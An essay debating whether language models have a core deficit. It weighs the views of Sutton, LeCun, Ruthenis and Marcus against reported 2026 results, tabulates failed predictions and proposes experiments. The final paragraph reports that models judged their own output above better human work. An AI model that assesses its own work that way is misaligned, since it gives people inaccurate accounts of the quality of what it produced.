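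Sutton doesn't think developers should build the missing abilities on top of a language model. He told Patel that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so the model cannot detect its errors. Patel pointed to systems that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is more like computation, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned.

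This is a large concession. Reasoning training gives a model a goal wherever there is a verifier, and Cursor's training does so using the reactions of real users. People choose those rewards, but Sutton's own agents need a reward too, and he calls the choice arbitrary, such as winning for chess or getting nuts for a squirrel. So the fact that people supply the reward doesn't show that X is missing.

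Sutton also complains about generalization, which he defines as the influence, good or bad, that training on one situation has on behaviour in others. He says that nothing in the training algorithm favours solutions that generalize well, and that when a network does generalize well, it is because researchers found a suitable design by trial and error. But evolution presumably shaped the human brain by trial and error too, so finding a design this way doesn't show that the resulting system can't generalize well.

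### The physical world

LeCun thinks the core ability language models lack is predicting the consequences of their actions. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown that almost no current agents can do this and that acting without it might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The article sums up his view of language models as "essentially a dead end".

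GPT-6 Astra has since written programs to model the rules of unfamiliar games and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. An agent built on a language model can therefore make its own world model, at least of a small and orderly world. LeCun's main complaint is about the physical world, where he called current systems "completely helpless", and grid games can't show whether he is right.

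Success at simulating physics wouldn't be enough for Sutton. Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton, at a conference in July, called it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator. Sutton wants a model that can answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He also said that nobody can build his design yet and that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

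LeCun has made two claims, one stronger than the other. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the field won't reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Tools, scaffolds and reasoning training are more than scaling, so their success can't refute that claim. But in *AI for the Real World*, Gamble discusses whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence and gives LeCun's answer as "Absolutely no". A language model with enough added parts could prove this stronger claim wrong.

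### What does needing help show?

Supporters often reply that an ability is what a system can do, so a system that plans has the ability to plan, whatever it is made of. This is a good answer to anyone who grants that the results are the same but still denies the ability. It doesn't answer premise 2, that systems get these results only where humans help them.

A better reply is that people need help as well. Patel made this argument to Sutton, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. A hunter in the Arctic has to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely, which is too much for anyone to work out alone, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton agreed, but called copying a small addition to trial-and-error learning. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence. Language models can prove theorems but learn from experience less well than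 most mammals, which suggests that the two abilities are easier to separate than Sutton thinks.

Ruthenis (2025) argues in *A Bear Case* that if language models had any seed of real agency, the simplest AutoGPT setup of early 2023 would have brought it out, and nobody would need ever more contrived scaffolds. That may be right about GPT-4. But Claude Opus 5.5 repaired about as many hard bugs with the minimal mini-SWE-agent as with Claude Code, so by Ruthenis's own test, a simple setup now brings out agency in programming. Models also build some of their own aids, as Astra did for the games, though people still supply most of the training tasks.

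### Predictions that failed

Some skeptics made forecasts that we can now check against their exact words. Ruthenis's forecasts date from March 2025. Marcus made his in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* and in a remark that Newport quotes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*.

| What the critic predicted | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring subtle improvements and nothing "paradigm-shifting" (Ruthenis) | GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 | Looks wrong, though the forecast was about much larger base models |
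| Longer chains of thought probably wouldn't lead to "math being solved" (Ruthenis) | Claude and a number theorist proved the Riemann hypothesis | Looking wrong, though "solved" has no clear meaning |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself would prove misleading or cherry-picked (Ruthenis) | A research system proved a conjecture from 2008 | Wrong, though people chose the problem |
| Reasoning training wouldn't generalize much beyond easily checked domains (Ruthenis) | Models still did poorly at research and design | Largely holding |
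| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 (Marcus) | OpenAI announced AGI, but ARC Prize didn't accept its score as proof | Holding on most definitions |
| Language models would never deliver the promised digital employees (Newport, quoting Marcus) | No model met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task | Not refuted |

Ruthenis had written that if mathematics were solved, it "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Many problems remain open, but the Riemann proof comes close enough to that condition for the rest of the forecast to deserve less trust. The forecast has failed most clearly on mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, while its predictions about ordinary jobs have mostly held. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a single deficit that affects everything a model does.

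### Moving standards

Supporters complain that skeptics find a new core deficit whenever a model overcomes the old one. Patel admits this and defends it. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that such work involves more than he had realized. He expects to do the same in 2030. By then, he thinks, models will be much better at continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but still won't have automated all knowledge work.

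It is reasonable to propose a new deficit after models pass a test if the evidence for it doesn't come from that test. Patel's evidence is economic. He argues that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for a system that could do what knowledge workers do, but were paying a tiny fraction of that.

A low score on a new benchmark is weaker evidence of a core deficit. ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" and designs each test around what people can do and current models can't. A low first score is therefore almost guaranteed, and it needn't mean that models have lacked the same ability all along. The time models take to do well on a test is better evidence. They took from 2019 to 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, while a model nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within about six months of its release. Either the gap is closing, or developers have become better at preparing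 for new tests.

Skeptics can also set their standard so high that nothing short of AGI would change their minds, as one reader complained in a comment on *A Bear Case*. Another replied that easier tests had misled people before, since chess was once thought to require general intelligence. That is a fair point, but a skeptic with such a high standard can't give much warning before AGI arrives.

Skeptics respond that each success is narrower than supporters claim. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that no single AI result in mathematics was a world-beating breakthrough, though some matched work in professional journals. By August there were many more results, and Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that they were generally either counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove or new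 applications of known techniques.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November isn't a counterexample. It may turn out to apply known techniques in new ways, but so does most of what human mathematicians publish. Byrnes sets a harder standard, coming up with new concepts that mathematicians find useful, and says models haven't met it. It will take time to see whether other mathematicians adopt ideas from the proof. The standard rose between April and August, but different people set it, so the rise isn't evidence that any one critic changed position.

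### Tests that could separate the two views

Both sides could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing on a test, and on what each result would mean, before anyone runs it.

Asawa complains in a conference talk that people discuss how smart agents are and not how much they learn. One test would measure how fast a model learns something for which no data exists, and Patel's example would suit it well. Several laboratories could stain their slides with a new dye, so that no model had seen such images, and give the same slides and spoken corrections to a model and to new technicians. The experimenters would count how many corrections each needed to agree with the laboratory's expert 95 percent of the time. If the model needed about as many as the technicians, and the same held for other small jobs, Patel's version of the argument would fail.

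Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would test the same thing more deeply, but removing everything that depends on linear algebra would take out much of physics, statistics and computer science. A model trained on what remained might fail because it was worse overall. To measure that effect, developers would need a second model trained with a similar amount of unrelated technical text removed.

Another test would measure transfer without new training. A developer could leave one field, such as law, out of a model's post-training and compare the result with an otherwise identical model that had practised law. Let *s*₀ be the score in law before any post-training, *s*₁ the score with practice in law, and *s*₂ the score with practice only in other fields. The share of the gain that transfers is

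(*s*₂ − *s*₀)/(*s*₁ − *s*₀).

If the scores were 50, 80 and 74, practice elsewhere would account for 80 percent of the gain, and training each skill separately would be mostly unnecessary. A share near zero would support ARC Prize's claim that models learn reasoning for particular tasks. Lawyers should grade written advice as well as questions with fixed answers, since the two may transfer differently.

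Researchers could also remove the parts that people designed. They would run one model on new tasks with a scaffold made by experts, with a scaffold the model had built itself, and with only a command line. If the model's own scaffold did as well as the experts', skeptics could no longer defend premise 2 by attributing the results to human scaffolds. Researchers should also remove the verifiers, so that the model has to decide when its work is good enough, and have people judge the work afterwards without knowing who did it. Epoch AI's November results suggest that current models would be bad at judging their own work, because the models tested preferred their own output to better work by people.
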